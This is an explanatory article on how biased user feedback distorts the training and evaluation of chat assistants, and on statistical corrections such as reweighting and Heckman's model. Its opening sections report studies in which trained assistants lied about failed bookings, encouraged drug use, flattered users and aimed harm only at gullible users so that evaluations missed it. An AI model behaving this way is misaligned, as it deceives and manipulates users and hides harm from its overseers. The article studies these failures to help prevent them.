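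These distortions become more serious when a company uses the scores for training, because the model then produces more of whatever raises them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A small Llama model held conversations with the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the results with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

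In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, ignored the failed attempt, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, when users wanted support for them.

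The model could also limit its harmful behaviour to a few users. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were gullible. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training, so an average over all users could easily hide such a problem.

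Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data also did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in some situations, so these results show that training can exploit such users but don't measure how common they are. In one setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, harmful choices always turn out to be pleasant. Later evidence from deployed assistants is less extreme but comes from real people.

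A well-known example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and led the model to flatter users. OpenAI reports that each change in the update, including the ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial on its own. It considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but thinks they probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

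OpenAI released the update after its offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval through flattery.

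In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither post includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Meta published a more direct test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, often in emotional conversations or as a friendly way to end a chat.

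The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward received alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
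| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many closing questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were not leaving. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data, so the model learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation. A reward for further messages would probably have taught it to keep people from leaving.

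The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to remain users, but this doesn't show that training for hearts makes people stay.

Han and colleagues' reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But it sometimes penalised valid refusals and was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Removing data that rewarded unsafe replies barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

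### Users with different aims write different prompts

A reply can also appear to have an effect that comes from the kind of person who received it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon and like them. Expertise affects both the reply, through the prompt, and the user's judgement of it, so it confounds the effect of the reply.

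Suppose 1,000 experts and 1,000 other users ask an assistant medical questions:

| | Technical replies | Plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts satisfied | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Other users satisfied | 40 of 100 (40%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| All users satisfied | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

Technical replies appear 15 percentage points better in the log because they mostly went to people who like them. If everyone received them, satisfaction would be 65%, the average of 90% and 40%, compared with 70% if everyone received plain replies.

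Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem using potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each possible choice. For a prompt x and two replies y and y′, let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if a user would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring y is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The log shows L only for the prompts and replies each user saw.

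To treat these observed preferences as the effect of the replies, the analyst needs two main assumptions. What a user would prefer must be unrelated to which prompt and replies they saw, and every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of occurring. The first assumption is likely to fail when people write their own prompts, because their aims affect both the prompt and the preference. If the log records those aims, the assumptions only need to hold among users with the same aim.

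Showing users two randomly chosen replies to their own prompt gives a fair comparison among people who write that kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how other people would judge the same replies. A reward model trained on experts' choices could still give high scores to the wrong kind of answer for beginners.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a public dataset in which some labellers judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups had written different kinds of prompts. An earlier team had added artificial labels showing how each group would have judged the other's examples, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how closely the labellers' aims matched the kinds of prompts in the training data.

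When each group had written only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models tested were right less than 55% of the time on the other kind, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data included more mixed cases. A model with a separate output for each aim did better than a basic one, and it improved further with training that discouraged it from encoding which aim an example came from.

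The researchers told all three models each labeller's aim, which a chat log rarely records. A company could ask users why they preferred a reply or infer their aims from earlier conversations. It could also ask randomly chosen people to judge replies to prompts they didn't write, although those people may not care about the questions.

Features of the replies can be confounded too. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which truthful replies also tended to follow instructions well. When the correlation between the two features was 0.9, the models were 67.6% accurate on similar data but 57.8% accurate on data where the features conflicted. If an assistant's friendliest replies are usually also its most useful, a reward model may have similar trouble telling which quality users liked.

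### When replies change what users want

An assistant's reply can also change what the user prefers. The errors described so far concern a preference that exists independently of the measurement. An analyst may misread it, hear only from some users or attribute it to the wrong cause, but better data could in principle reveal it.

Suppose that in a survey of 100 writers, 70 prefer blunt comments on their drafts to flattering ones. In a second survey, after the same writers have used a flattering assistant for three months, 60 prefer flattering comments. If everyone answers honestly both times, the results differ because the writers' preferences changed, and neither survey contains an error that weighting or a larger sample could correct.

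A company could still measure the change by recording users' preferences before they try the product, randomly assigning them to the two assistants, and asking again later. This would show how far each assistant had shifted preferences, but whether the company should satisfy the earlier preferences or the later ones is a value judgement. The answer may depend on how the change came about. Someone who learns to program with an assistant may come to prefer shorter code for good reasons, while someone who has grown dependent on praise may not endorse the change on reflection.

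Asking people later whether they regret an interaction helps in some cases. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted and acted on false beliefs that Claude validated still expressed belief in them rather than regret. An evaluator can check a false belief against the facts but has no such independent test for a changed taste.

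The study found signs of distorted actions in only 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. It describes both figures as likely underestimates, because people may not return to report regret or may never notice the change. It did not track users across conversations, so it could not detect a gradual shift in what people like.

A system rewarded for human approval has an incentive to influence the people who give it. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated this in recommender systems, and say it is unclear whether any proposed remedy works without unrealistic assumptions. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight should catch replies people soon regret, but it would also reward an assistant for satisfying tastes it had created.

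## Reweighting for selection the log can explain

If a log records everything that affects both satisfaction and the decision to rate, an analyst can correct for selection by letting each rating stand in for similar replies that nobody rated. Suppose an assistant gives 500 replies to coding requests and 500 to casual chat:

| | Coding | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
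| Replies that satisfy | 300 (60%) | 450 (90%) | 750 (75%) |
| Ratings | 50 (10%) | 10 (2%) | 60 |
| Thumbs-up | 30 | 9 | 39 (65%) |
| Weight of each rating | 10 | 50 | |
| Weighted thumbs-up | 300 | 450 | 750 (75%) |

Raw approval is 65%, ten points too low, because 50 of the 60 ratings are for coding replies. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each rating by one over its probability of being observed. Users rate one coding reply in 10 and one chat reply in 50, so each coding rating counts as 10 replies and each chat rating counts as 50. The weighted approval is 75%, which is the true figure.

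*Post-stratification* weights each task's approval rate by the task's share of all replies, as in the earlier coding and writing example. Here it gives half of 60% plus half of 90%, which is also 75%. The two methods agree whenever the groups, or strata, are the only recorded causes of response and the analyst estimates the response propensity as the share of replies rated in each stratum. If a stratum has N replies, n ratings and k thumbs-up, propensity weighting estimates k × N/n satisfied replies, which is N times the stratum's approval rate, k/n.

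Post-stratification becomes impractical with many features. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 strata, many of which would contain no ratings. Analysts then usually estimate the propensity with a logistic regression and weight each rating by the inverse of the estimate.

### Why the weights work

As before, R is 1 if the user rated the reply, Y is 1 if it satisfied them, and X is what the log records. If π(X) is the response propensity, P(R = 1 | X), then:

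E[RY/π(X)] = E[E(R | X) × E(Y | X) / π(X)] = E[E(Y | X)] = E[Y]

Splitting the average of RY into an average of R and an average of Y is valid only if, among replies with the same X, whether a reply is rated is unrelated to satisfaction. This is the missing-at-random assumption. After the split, E(R | X) cancels with π(X) because the two are equal.

In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) trace this method to a 1952 paper on surveys, where statisticians choose the selection probabilities. Users decide whether to rate a chat reply, so an analyst has to estimate those probabilities. Kang and Schafer also recommend dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of replies, which often makes the estimate more precise.

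Large weights make an estimate depend on a few people. If one chat user in the example had given a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, the estimate would have fallen by five points, compared with one point for a coding user.

### Three assumptions

Weighting requires feedback to be missing at random, so the log must record everything that affects both whether users rate a response and how satisfied they are with it. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, stress that no statistical test can confirm that it does.

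Every kind of reply must also have some chance of getting a rating. If an app's voice mode has no rating button, reweighting cannot recover the opinions of people who use it. Small samples can cause the same problem by chance. If users rate 1% of replies, a topic with 100 replies has a 37% chance of getting no ratings.

Finally, the propensity model must be correct. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for the bias when it isn't. If the analyst uses an estimate π̂ and divides by the number of replies, the result is off by the average of Y × (π/π̂ − 1). An error of a given size therefore biases the result more when the propensity is small. Estimating the coding propensity as 11% instead of 10% lowers the result from 75% to 72%, while estimating the chat propensity as 3% instead of 2% lowers it to 60%. Dividing by the sum of the weights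 instead would reduce that 15-point drop to three points.

### When dissatisfied users rate more often

Now suppose that, within each topic, dissatisfied users are 2.25 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Each topic still gets the same number of ratings, but only 20 of the 50 coding ratings and 8 of the 10 chat ratings are positive. Raw approval falls to 47%. The weights are still 10 for coding and 50 for chat, so the weighted estimate is (20 × 10 + 8 × 50)/1,000, or 60%. Weighting corrects for the mix of topics, but the estimate is still 15 points too low.

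Checking the propensity model's fit would not reveal the problem, because the model still correctly predicts that users rate 10% of coding replies and 2% of chat replies.

Weighting can make an estimate worse if it removes only one of two biases that offset each other. Suppose satisfied coding users are about twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, giving 38 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, while the chat ratings remain at 9 and 1. Raw approval is 78% and the weighted estimate is 83%, which is further from the true 75%. Xuan and colleagues found a similar case in simulated clinical trials, but called it unusual. In most of their scenarios, weighting did better than an unweighted analysis.

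### Weights for early exit

To estimate how satisfied users would have been with the sixth reply if nobody had left, an analyst can weight each remaining user by one over the probability of staying that long. That probability is the product of similar users' chances of staying after each earlier reply, which is the value of their survival curve at that point.

If a user stays with probability 0.8 at five successive points, the probability of staying throughout is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the weight is the inverse of that, about 3. Weighting changes the result only if the weights differ between users. Suppose people whose code works stay with probability 0.9 each time, and people whose code fails stay with probability 0.7. The weights are then about 1.7 and 6, so the few remaining users with failing code count for more.

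The analyst must multiply the weight again if only some of the remaining users give ratings. If 5% of them rate the sixth reply, a weight of 3 becomes about 60. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, a study of children with HIV in Kenya, similarly multiplies the probabilities that a child had a first viral-load test, returned for a second visit and had another test there.

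These weights rely on *sequential missing at random*, the assumption that each decision to leave depends only on what is in the log so far. If a bad answer drives someone away, the log must contain enough to show that the answer was bad. Small errors in the model also compound. If the true probability of staying is 0.8 but the model estimates 0.85, the weight after five replies is 2.3 instead of 3.1. After 20 replies it is 26 instead of 87.

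Ratings are harder to model than exits because a user may rate the second reply, skip the third and rate the fourth. Five replies can be rated or left unrated in 32 combinations, whereas a conversation of up to five replies can have only five lengths. *On Inverse Probability Weighting for Nonmonotone Missing at Random Data* (2014) explains that it is difficult to build a coherent model of such patterns. This matters when an analyst wants to use earlier ratings to predict later ones, since many of the earlier ratings will be missing too.

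### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also fit an *outcome model*, which predicts satisfaction from the recorded features and so provides a guess for every unrated reply. Doubly robust estimation combines these predictions with weighting:

estimate = average of [m(X) + R × (Y − m(X))/π(X)]

Here m(X) is the predicted probability that a reply satisfies the user. For an unrated reply, R is 0, so the formula uses only the prediction. For a rated reply, the formula adds the weighted difference between the user's opinion and the prediction.

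In the original coding and chat example, this gives the right answer if either model is correct:

| Predicted satisfaction | Assumed response propensity | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every reply (wrong) | 10% coding, 2% chat (right) | 70% | +5 points | 75% |
| 60% coding, 90% chat (right) | 6% for every reply (wrong) | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 70% for every reply (wrong) | 6% for every reply (wrong) | 70% | −5 points | 65% |

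In the top row, the outcome model predicts 35 thumbs-up from the 50 coding ratings, but users gave 30. It predicts 7 from the 10 chat ratings, but users gave 9. The correction is (−5 × 10 + 2 × 50)/1,000, or five points.

"Doubly" means the analyst has two chances to choose a correct model. Double robustness doesn't protect against causes missing from the log, and *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) lists recording all relevant features as a separate requirement. In the example where dissatisfied users rate more often, an outcome model trained on the ratings would predict 40% for coding and 80% for chat. Those predictions match the ratings perfectly, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60%.

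The method can also perform badly when both models are slightly wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated a survey with a true mean of 210, in which half the people responded and those who did averaged 200. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the features, which produced models that looked trustworthy but were wrong. With samples of 1,000, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12 for weighting and 157 for the doubly robust formula.

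A few enormous weights caused much of that last figure. The median error was only 5.3, but the other two methods still did better, at 1.2 and 2.8. Other doubly robust formulas gave more stable results, but none that Kang and Schafer tried beat the outcome model alone. Their outcome model had an advantage because the recorded features predicted the outcome very well. When features predict poorly, an outcome model's estimate moves towards the raw average and takes on its bias. This is a serious risk with chat logs, because satisfaction is hard to predict from text.

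Correcting for early exit requires a pair of models at each point where users can leave. Rotnitzky, Robins and Babino (2017), in *On the multiply robust estimation of the mean of the g-functional*, show that some estimators need only one correct model in each pair, so with five exits, any of 32 combinations of correct models is enough. But they think all the simple models are quite likely wrong, and recommend flexible machine-learning models instead. They fit these models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that no model makes predictions for the cases it was fitted on. With flexible models, the estimators that allow more combinations usually lose their advantage.

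### Limiting large weights

Analysts often *clip* the weights, meaning that they replace any weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. This makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the selection bias. In the original example, dividing by the sum of the weights gives:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimate | Effect of one chat user changing their rating |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 5.0 points |
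| 25 | 70% | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 65% | 1.7 points |

Clipping at 25 has the same effect as assuming users rate 4% of chat replies instead of 2%. Clipping at 10 gives every rating the same weight and returns the raw average. Schnabel and colleagues' analysis suggests that overestimating small propensities can be worthwhile if the gain in stability exceeds the added bias.

Researchers often set the limit on weights by convention. *Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation*, a study of older people's cognition, clips its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. An analyst of chat logs should report the estimate under several limits. If the estimate changes greatly from one limit to another, it depends on a few ratings.

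Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the cases with the largest weights, because those respondents provide the best information about people who don't respond. An alternative is to sort replies into five groups by estimated propensity and post-stratify. In their simulation, with a wrong propensity model and samples of 1,000, this reduced the typical error from 12 to 3.2.

### Which features belong in the model

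The propensity model should include features that affect both whether users rate a reply and how satisfied they are with it, such as the task, the user's experience with the product, the device and the length of the reply. Including features that predict only satisfaction can make the estimate more precise. Including a feature that affects only whether users rate, such as a randomly chosen button colour, makes the weights more variable without reducing bias.

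Reweighting on anything the user does after reading the reply requires more care, because satisfaction may have caused it. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a reply, and 800 are satisfied. Half of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied users are talkative. Talkative users rate 10% of the time and quiet users 2%, regardless of satisfaction. The unweighted approval rate among raters is therefore 80%, the same as among all users.

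Now suppose that talkative users write "thanks" when satisfied and nobody else does, and that the analyst adds thanks to the propensity model:

| | Replies | Truly satisfied | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wrote "thanks" | 400 | 400 (100%) | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| User did not | 600 | 400 (67%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |

The weighted estimate is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%, so the correction has created a 16-point error. Writing thanks is a collider, because satisfaction and talkativeness both cause it. Among users who didn't write thanks, the talkative ones are all dissatisfied, and they supply half of that group's ratings.

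Leaving out a feature caused by satisfaction can also be a mistake. If the product asks for a rating mainly after someone copies a reply, copying explains why satisfied users rate more often, so the model should include it. The analyst has to know how the product collects ratings, because including the feature would improve predictive accuracy whether or not it belongs in the model.

The propensity model should exclude features that are part of the rating process. If a comment box opens only after a user rates a reply, a comment perfectly predicts a rating. If every rater left a comment, a model that used this feature would give every rating a propensity of 1, and the weighted average would equal the unweighted one.

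Frustration with the third reply is caused by that reply, but it may also make the user leave before the fourth, so it belongs in the model of that early exit. Xuan and colleagues explain why adding such a feature to a regression that compares two treatments biases the results. If assistant A causes more frustration than B, comparing only equally frustrated users hides part of the harm A does. Weighting can use frustration to correct for exits without removing this difference between the assistants.

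### From song ratings to reward models

Researchers developed many of these methods for recommender systems, where people mostly rate things they chose themselves. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study of Yahoo's internet radio service in which 5,400 listeners each rated ten randomly chosen songs. The researchers compared these ratings with the listeners' ordinary ones. About 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

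The researchers estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of appearing in the ordinary ratings if the listener would give it five stars, and a 1.4% chance if they would give it one. Yet 78% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they hated. Both can be true, because listeners could influence what the station played and probably heard few songs they hated. Similarly, chat users may complain freely about poor coding answers but rarely ask for code once they have learned to expect poor answers.

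Marlin and colleagues used these response rates to reduce their model's average error on random songs from 1.21 stars to 0.71. They needed a random sample to estimate the rates because the ordinary ratings contained no information about songs that listeners had chosen not to rate.

Schnabel and colleagues applied inverse probability weighting to the same data, using some of the random ratings to estimate how response depended on the number of stars. This reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 online workers rated coats they had chosen to look at and others picked at random. This time the propensity model used only recorded features, such as the worker's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat, and the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in other ways, but the smaller improvement is a better guide to what a company can expect from its log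 alone.

In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) studied systems that ask users which topics they like before recommending anything. They found no public data on such conversations, so they simulated them by grouping Yahoo's songs into artificial topics. With 25 topics, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 2.56 to 1.08 but barely improved the ranking of the top three topics, from 0.746 to 0.751 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a fully artificial dataset with weak selection bias, weighting reduced the error but made the ranking slightly worse. This is a concern for reward models, which need to rank replies correctly.

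Wang and colleagues tested similar methods on reward models for language models. They took three datasets with known quality labels and simulated which replies users would copy. The scores show how well each reward model recovered the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied reply as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
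| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM, their new method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections did poorly partly because they also treated uncopied replies as disliked, and weighting can't fix wrong labels. For each reply, ImplicitRM instead estimates the probability that the user likes it and the probability that the user is inclined to copy replies of that kind. Suppose these are 80% and 30%. The chance of no copy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3, or 76%, and the chance that the user likes the reply but doesn't copy it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. An uncopied reply therefore counts as 74% liked (56/76) and 26% disliked. The method uses these fractions to update both estimates, then repeats the calculation.

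Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the fractions are correct, but a log of copies doesn't guarantee that they are. A 24% copy rate could mean that users like 80% of replies and copy 30% of those, or that they like 30% and copy 80% of those. The two probabilities are interchangeable in ImplicitRM's formulas, so an analyst needs outside information, such as a variable that affects copying but not liking, to tell them apart.

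## Heckman's correction for selection the log cannot explain

Weighting fails when two conversations look the same in the log but the less satisfied user is more likely to rate. James Heckman developed a correction for this kind of selection in the 1970s. It allows unrecorded causes of rating to be related to satisfaction, but it requires an assumption about the form of that relationship and, in practice, a variable that affects whether users rate but not how satisfied they are.

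The standard account is Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a 1977 working paper published in 1979. It studies the wages and working hours of married women. Economists see wages only for women who have jobs, and women without jobs might have earned more or less than employed women with the same education. In Heckman's data, 812 of 1,735 women had worked in 1966. Chat logs have a similar gap where ratings are missing.

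### An outcome equation and a response equation

The outcome equation describes the score Y that a user would give a reply:

Y = Xβ + ε

X holds the recorded features that affect satisfaction, such as the task, and β holds their effects. The error ε covers everything else that affects satisfaction.

The response equation describes who rates. A user rates if

Zγ + u > 0

The left-hand side is the user's inclination to rate. Z contains the recorded features that affect this inclination, γ contains their effects, and u covers unrecorded influences, such as how much the user likes to complain.

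Heckman's correction assumes that ε and u follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. ε has standard deviation σ, u has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is 0, feedback is missing at random and the methods for that case work. If ρ is negative, users are more likely to rate when they are less happy than their recorded features would predict.

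### Where the extra term comes from

Let c stand for Zγ. A user rates when u is greater than −c. This happens with probability Φ(c), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of c.

Joint normality means ε = ρσu + v, where v averages zero and is unrelated to u, so among users who rate, the average of ε is ρσ times the average of u.

To find the average of u among these users, the analyst integrates uφ(u) from −c upwards and divides by Φ(c), where φ is the height of the normal curve. The derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), so the integral equals φ(c). The average observed score is therefore

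E[Y | X, Z, rated] = Xβ + ρσλ(c), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is 2.06 when 5% of users respond, 1.40 when 20% do and 0.80 when half do. It approaches zero as the response rate approaches 100%. An ordinary regression on the rated replies leaves out the term ρσλ, so Heckman treats selection bias as a case of omitting a relevant variable.

### The two-step procedure

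The analyst first predicts which replies users rate by fitting a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the normal curve. This step needs the features of both rated and unrated replies. The fitted model gives a value of λ for each rated reply.

The second step is an ordinary regression of the ratings on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To estimate average satisfaction, the analyst averages Xβ over all replies, rated or not, and leaves out the λ term.

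The usual formulas for standard errors are wrong here, partly because λ is itself an estimate. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed the method's use in criminology in *Is the Magic Still There?* and found that uncorrected standard errors were 10% to 30% too small in their data. An analyst can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which gives more precise results if the errors are normal but depends more heavily on that assumption.

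### A faint request and a prominent one

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to see either a faint or a prominent request for a star rating.

| | Faint request | Prominent request |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rate | 5% | 20% |
| Mean rating | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| λ | 2.06 | 1.40 |

Random assignment makes average satisfaction, μ, the same in both groups apart from chance. The model then gives two equations:

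3.00 = μ + 2.06ρσ

3.33 = μ + 1.40ρσ

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives −0.33 = 0.66ρσ, so ρσ is about −0.5. The corrected mean is 3.00 + 0.5 × 2.06, or about 4.03 stars. The prominent group gives the same answer, 3.33 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 4.03. Two equations with two unknowns almost always have an exact solution, so this agreement isn't evidence for the model.

Weighting would change nothing in this example, because every rating within a group would get the same weight.

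The corrected mean is also less precise than the means used to calculate it. With 10,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2 stars in the ratings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.75 to 4.30. The interval for the prominent group's own mean extends only about 0.05 stars on either side.

### What the normal curve adds to randomisation

Because the company assigned the requests at random, the gap of 0.33 stars must come from differences in who rated, provided that the request itself doesn't affect satisfaction or scoring. If everyone who would answer the faint request would also answer the prominent one, the extra 15% of users who answer only the prominent one give an average score of (20% × 3.33 − 5% × 3.00)/15%, or 3.44 stars. Users who need more prompting are therefore happier on average than the 5% who answer the faint request, and this conclusion doesn't require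 assuming a normal curve.

The other 80% of users rate in neither case. For the overall mean to be 4.03, they must average 4.20 stars, and that figure comes from assuming that the pattern continues along a normal curve. Other assumptions fit both groups equally well:

| As users become less inclined to rate, satisfaction | Mean of the silent 80% | Overall mean | Predicted mean rating if 10% respond |
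|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off after the first 5% of users | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.22 |
| Rises in proportion to −u, where u follows a logistic curve | 4.03 | 3.89 | 3.16 |
| Rises in proportion to −u, where u follows a normal curve | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.15 |
| Rises by the same amount with each percentile of users | 5.53 | 5.09 | 3.11 |

The analyst can reject the bottom row because nobody can give more than five stars. The logistic curve is a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, and replacing the normal curve with it lowers the overall mean by 0.14 stars. A third group of users with a response rate of 10% would hardly help the analyst choose between the two curves, since their predictions for it differ by only 0.01 stars. A much more insistent request that most users answered would help more because it would leave fewer users whose ratings the analyst has to guess.

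The model can fail badly when very happy and very unhappy users both rate often. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down as mostly coming from these extremes. Suppose each request goes to 1,000 users:

| | Users | Would give | Rate after faint request | Rate after prominent request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | 100 | 1 star | 20 | 40 |
| Content | 600 | 4 stars | 0 | 80 |
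| Delighted | 300 | 5 stars | 30 | 80 |
| Mean | | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Response rates are again 5% and 20%, so λ is still 2.06 and 1.40. Heckman's formula gives a corrected mean of about 4.6, which is further from the true mean of 4.0 than the prominent group's raw mean of 3.8. The correction fails even though the assignment was random and the request changed nobody's opinion. The formula uses a single correlation between users' opinions and their decision to rate, which cannot describe both users who rate because they are furious and users who rate because they are delighted.

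### Which variables satisfy the exclusion restriction?

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that a variable affects whether users give feedback but not the satisfaction being measured. In the example, that variable is the prominence of the request. It belongs in Z but not in X. (A shadow variable has roughly the opposite role, since it is related to satisfaction but not to response once satisfaction is known.)

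| Variable | Does it satisfy the restriction? |
|---|---|
| Prominence of the request, assigned at random | Usually, unless a prominent request annoys users or changes how they score |
| Position of the rating button, assigned at random | Usually, but a small move may barely change who responds |
| Position of the button on phones and desktops | No, because phone and desktop users may differ in satisfaction |
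| A redesign that reaches everyone at once | Rarely, because the users, tasks and assistant may change too |
| Reply delay | No, because waiting can itself reduce satisfaction |
| How often the user rated in the past | Rarely, because people with more complaints may rate more often |

Random assignment alone is not enough. If a company delayed replies at random, the delay would still make some users less satisfied. Asking for a rating before the user has tried the answer can also change the score, because the user is judging the answer's appearance instead of its results.

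Small violations matter because the formula magnifies them. In the star-rating example, the corrected mean equals 3.11 times the prominent group's mean minus 2.11 times the faint group's. If the prominent request made people score 0.1 stars higher out of politeness, the corrected mean would be 0.31 stars too high.

The variable must also have a large effect on response. If the prominent request had raised the response rate from 5% to only 6%, the two values of λ would have been 2.06 and 1.99. The same 0.1-star error would then have moved the corrected mean by about 2.7 stars.

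The standard model also assumes that a more prominent request raises everyone's inclination to rate by the same amount. A prominent request may instead weaken the link between satisfaction and rating, because fewer people need a strong opinion before they respond. *When outcome heterogeneously matters for selection* explains that Heckman's estimator is inconsistent in such cases, so it can stay wrong even with unlimited data. If ρσ were −0.36 for the faint request and −0.30 for the prominent one, the mean ratings of 3.00 and 3.33 would imply an overall mean of 3.75 instead of 4.03.

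### Testing the restriction

Heckman notes that selection bias can make a variable appear to affect an outcome when it doesn't, if the analyst looks only at people whose outcomes are observed. For example, children may seem to lower women's wages because they affect which women work. In the star-rating example, the prominence of the request seems to affect satisfaction among users who rate. This suggests either selection or a failure of the exclusion restriction, but we can't tell which from the two means alone.

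Huber and Mellace give a partial test in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*. It checks the exclusion restriction together with monotonicity, the assumption that the prominent request never discourages anyone who would have answered the faint one. If both hold, the users who would answer the faint request make up a quarter of those who would answer the prominent one (5% out of 20%), and they give the same scores whichever request they see.

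Suppose 40% of ratings after the faint request are one star. At least 10% of ratings after the prominent request must then be one star, because a quarter of the ratings after that request come from the same kind of people. If the actual share is 6%, at least one assumption is false. Passing this test doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because the share can be 10% or more even when an assumption is false.

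Huber and Mellace applied the test to two variables that economists often use in studies of women's wages. Across eight applications, the assumptions were probably false for the husband's income or other family income, but the test could not reject them for the number of young children. Economists had good reasons to expect family income to affect whether a woman works, but it may also be related to the wage she could earn.

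In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the incentives for taking part in a survey about work and compared the results with administrative records covering the full population, which is a rare check. Participants differed greatly from people who didn't take part. A model that allowed for two unrecorded influences on participation came closer to the truth than the other methods tested. The study supports randomising incentives but suggests that Heckman's single scale of inclination to take part may be too simple.

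### Relying on curvature alone

Heckman's formulas can produce an estimate without an excluded variable. If Z and X contain the same features, λ still differs from a weighted sum of those features because it is a curved function of c. The regression uses this curvature to separate a feature's effect on satisfaction from its effect on who rates.

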